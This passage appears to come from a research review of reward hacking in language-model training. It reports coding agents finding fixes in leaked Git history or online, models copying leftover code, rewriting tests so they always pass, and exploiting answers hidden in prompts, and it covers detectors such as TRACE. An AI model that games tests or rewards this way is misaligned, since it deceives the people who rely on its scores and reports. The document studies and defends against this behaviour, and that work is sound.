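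SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such tasks, had this flaw. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites a September 2025 report that agents such as Claude Sonnet 4 were looking ahead at commits that contained the solution. Xiaomi's MiMo team found the same flaw and, to examine its effect on training, trained the model Qwen3-32B on uncleaned tasks and counted commands such as "git log --all" in the model's attempts (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). These counts are a rough measure of hacking, since Gui treats that command as ordinary engineering practice.

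*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how much the leak raises scores. It tests eight models on 300 tasks in several programming languages, before and after removing the later commits from the history. No model scored higher after the removal. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.

The web leaks more solutions than the project files do. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a coding tool company. A second model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and judged that Opus had found the fix online in 57% of them and in the Git history in 9%. Sealing off the history and restricting internet access lowered Opus's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. Most of that drop probably comes from the web, which is unrelated to how the project was restored.

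These tests used finished models, but during training a leak also affects what the model learns. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task, including adding a missing feature to a project. Some projects still contained the feature's code in build folders, installed copies or package caches. In one early run, the model copied from such places in 12% of its attempts at the feature-adding tasks, and these attempts made up 43% of those that earned a reward.

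The second figure matters more because the update reinforces rewarded attempts. Zhang and colleagues compare each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail without copying, and one copies the code and passes. The copy gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/7, so the update makes copying more likely and honest attempts less likely. This can easily happen on hard tasks. In a preliminary test, a similar model failed all eight attempts at about 83% of the feature tasks. A leak keeps training from stalling when rewards are sparse, but only by teaching the model to look for the answer.

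Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had found, including Git history, build files, installed copies and duplicate source folders. They also restored the protected test files before grading, so that a model couldn't pass by editing them.

Xiaomi's team went further in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). They kept each project's history only up to the starting commit, cleared caches and leftover build files, and blocked network access. They then used a "hack agent" to search for remaining ways to cheat. It found many that they hadn't seen in training, and they repeated the clean-up until the agent found no more. During training, a grading model compared the attempts at most coding tasks and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. That figure excludes any hacks the grader missed, and because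 the team used all these measures together, we can't tell which mattered most.

A model may search for a leaked answer even from a clean start, which doesn't contain one. Gui gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as Linux, with no later commits and no network access. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some searched the project's history, then Git's raw storage, then the rest of the disk. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment can't confirm that, because it tested finished models whose training Gui did not control. If Gui is right, training from starts that leak answers can lead a model to search for them from clean starts too.

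The danger comes from having a finished solution on the machine. Xiaomi's team notes that building a project with the correct patch already applied can leave traces of the patch. This could happen whether a human or a model wrote the patch. A state that an agent saves during its own search, before it has solved the task, carries less risk because there is no solution to leave traces.

### Hints that give away the answer

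In mathematics, some writers state the answer in the first line of a solution and then prove it. A model that starts from the opening of such a solution already has the answer it needs for the reward, even if nearly all of the reasoning is missing.

Wang and colleagues placed the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and trained small Qwen models with a reward for correct final answers. The models learned to use the number while writing reasoning that looked like an ordinary solution. To identify these cases, the researchers replaced the number with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they counted its original success as a hack.

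This check works only when the researchers know where the leak is. Their detection method, TRACE, doesn't need to know. It relies on the idea that a model using a shortcut has the answer long before its written reasoning gets there. The method has four steps:

1. It cuts the model's reasoning off at several points.
2. At each cut, it forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics it collects five answers.
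3. It calculates the average reward at each cut.
4. It plots the reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measures the area under the curve.

If R(x) is the average reward after the first fraction x of the reasoning, the score is

TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx.

The table gives an invented example with five cuts, joined by straight lines.

| Model | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
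| Uses a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |

TRACE counts a response as a hack if its score is above the model's average before training. This threshold is too lenient if the model already used the leak before training.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They measured both with the F1 score, which is 1 when a detector finds every hack and raises no false alarms. In one test on mathematics, TRACE came close to 1, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In a similar test on programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 on mathematics when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a leaked answer.

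In a further experiment, the researchers varied how much work the hint required by replacing a plain answer such as 12 with a sum such as 3×3+3, and by making some hints longer. The model took longer to learn to use the more complicated hints, but its reward approached the maximum with all of them. This suggests that disguising an answer in a prefix would only delay the hacking. The researchers used only the reading model to look for hacks in this experiment. It detected the use of complicated hints, because the model being trained had to write out the calculation, but it missed the use of plain ones.

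*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later improved on TRACE in the same mathematics and programming tasks. Its method calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make each response more likely, and sorts the responses into two groups by the direction of that change. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each group to see which group contains the hacks. Its F1 score on programming was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE.

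### Partial solutions and leaked answers

A model can simply copy a leaked answer, but it still has to finish a legitimate partial solution. Some prefixes fall in between because they contain the decisive calculation and leave only a line of arithmetic. The planted hints in these experiments were complete answers, so the results don't show how often models exploit ordinary partial solutions.

TRACE would need some adjustment before it could test for reward hacking in models that start from partial solutions. A model that receives 80% of a good solution can often answer early because most of the work is done, so a high score wouldn't prove that it had cheated. Swapping in a wrong prefix would also be inconclusive, because a model that builds honestly on a faulty step might fail along with one that copies answers.

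A simpler check would be to ask the model for an answer right after the prefix, before it writes any reasoning. If it succeeds much more often than without the prefix, the prefix probably reveals too much of the answer. The trainer can also test the model without any prefix. Models trained with POPE and PrefixRL improved on such tests, so they can't merely have learned to copy answers from the prompt.

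Short prefixes reduce the risk because they usually contain less of the solution. But Qu and colleagues' rule, which keeps the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once, could select a prefix that contains the answer if the solution states it in the first line. A trainer could prevent this by removing early statements of the answer before cutting the solution into prefixes.

Prefixes from a model's own reasoning may also leak the answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues note that reasoning models sometimes keep writing after they have the correct answer. PrefixRL uses up to the first 80% of a text as a prefix, so the prefix could already contain the answer. Human solutions are usually shorter and contain less rechecking, so this leak is probably rarer in them.

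Training without prefixes doesn't prevent shortcuts either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied correct answers that models reach by guessing, trying numbers or checking a remembered answer when the problem calls for a derivation. They found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers.

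Ren and colleagues tested finished models and gave them no hints. In training, a reward for correct final answers would reinforce a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. On a hard problem, guesses may be the only successful attempts from the original prompt. Starting from a good partial solution could make sound derivations succeed more often, so that they make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts. A human prefix could therefore reduce hacking, but this is an inference, because these experiments did not compare training with and without prefixes.

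### Demonstrations that contain hacks

Human starts can also come from someone who cheated, like a saved game from a player who was exploiting a bug. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied flawed demonstrations in a small programming task where the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. One file contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

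Training rewards the model for passing the test. The researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original problem, so they can count hacks exactly.

The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the demonstrations that passed the test, as a trainer without access to the true answers might do. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 demonstrations were hacks.

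Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. The others were then trained to copy the demonstrations before reinforcement learning. They still almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, but the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B later peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in a final test. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

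In a further experiment, the researchers gave three small models 2,000 demonstrations each and varied only the proportion that were hacks. When 5% were hacks, hacking began later than at 10% or 20%. For two of the models, the hacking rate also levelled off lower, at about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher proportions. The third model reached about 80% at all three proportions.

The models also hacked more on other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and hid the others. Another language model then looked for solutions that just returned the expected outputs of the visible tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to hack even without the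 demonstrations, so its rise can't be attributed to them alone.

With the hacks removed from the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B almost never hacked during reinforcement learning and eventually solved about 78% of the problems legitimately. The harm therefore came from the few bad examples, not from copying demonstrations as such.

The models in *Countdown-Code* trained on the demonstrator's actions. The update skips a masked prefix, so *Countdown-Code* doesn't show what flawed prefixes would do. Their effect probably depends on where the prefix ends. If it already includes the edit that disables the test, and the system keeps that edit, every attempt in the group passes and the model learns nothing from them. If the prefix stops just before the edit, some attempts may make the edit and others may not. The model would then write the hack itself, and the update would reinforce it.

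Researchers could test whether human prefixes affect reward hacking by training models with and without them in the same environment, under the same flawed reward, and counting the hacks. The studies of leaks, hints and flawed demonstrations don't include this comparison, so any claim that human prefixes increase or reduce hacking is inferred from related experiments.

### Learned reward models

A reward model trained on people's preferences is least reliable for texts unlike the ones those people compared. If a language model is trained on the reward model's scores for too long, the predicted reward can keep rising while the writing gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

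Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use human demonstrations to limit reward hacking. They score the demonstrations with the reward model, then train the language model to get a similar score for the same prompt instead of the highest score it can. If a person's summary scores 6, an output that scores 9 is further from the target than one that scores 5, so training doesn't favor the higher score.

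On three language tasks, the method reduced over-optimisation and performed about as well as carefully tuned alternatives. Those alternatives penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and finding the right penalty takes a lot of computation. The method uses the demonstrations to set a target for the reward, so the results are about changing the objective rather than the starting state.

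A model can also match a person's score without behaving like the person. If the boat in CoastRunners had been trained to reach a human score, it would have gained nothing by scoring higher, but it could still have reached that score by circling the lagoon for less time than it did.

The dataset-reset method of Chang and colleagues starts the policy at random points in existing texts and has it write the rest. This could limit over-optimisation, because the first part of each text comes from the data and the reward model is more likely to score it accurately. But the policy still writes the ending, so if the reward model overrates a certain closing phrase, the policy can practise adding it in every episode. It gets less practice at exploiting an overrated opening, because most episodes begin after the opening. Resets might therefore reduce reward hacking more in openings than in endings.

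Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred their policy's texts to those from standard training, which indirectly supports the method. A policy that had only exploited errors in the reward model would probably have done worse with a different judge, unless GPT-4 made the same errors. However, win rates between finished policies don't show when over-optimisation begins or how quickly it grows. To measure that, researchers could train with and without resets on the same reward model and ask people to judge the texts at several stages. If resets help, people's ratings should keep rising with the predicted reward for longer than without them.
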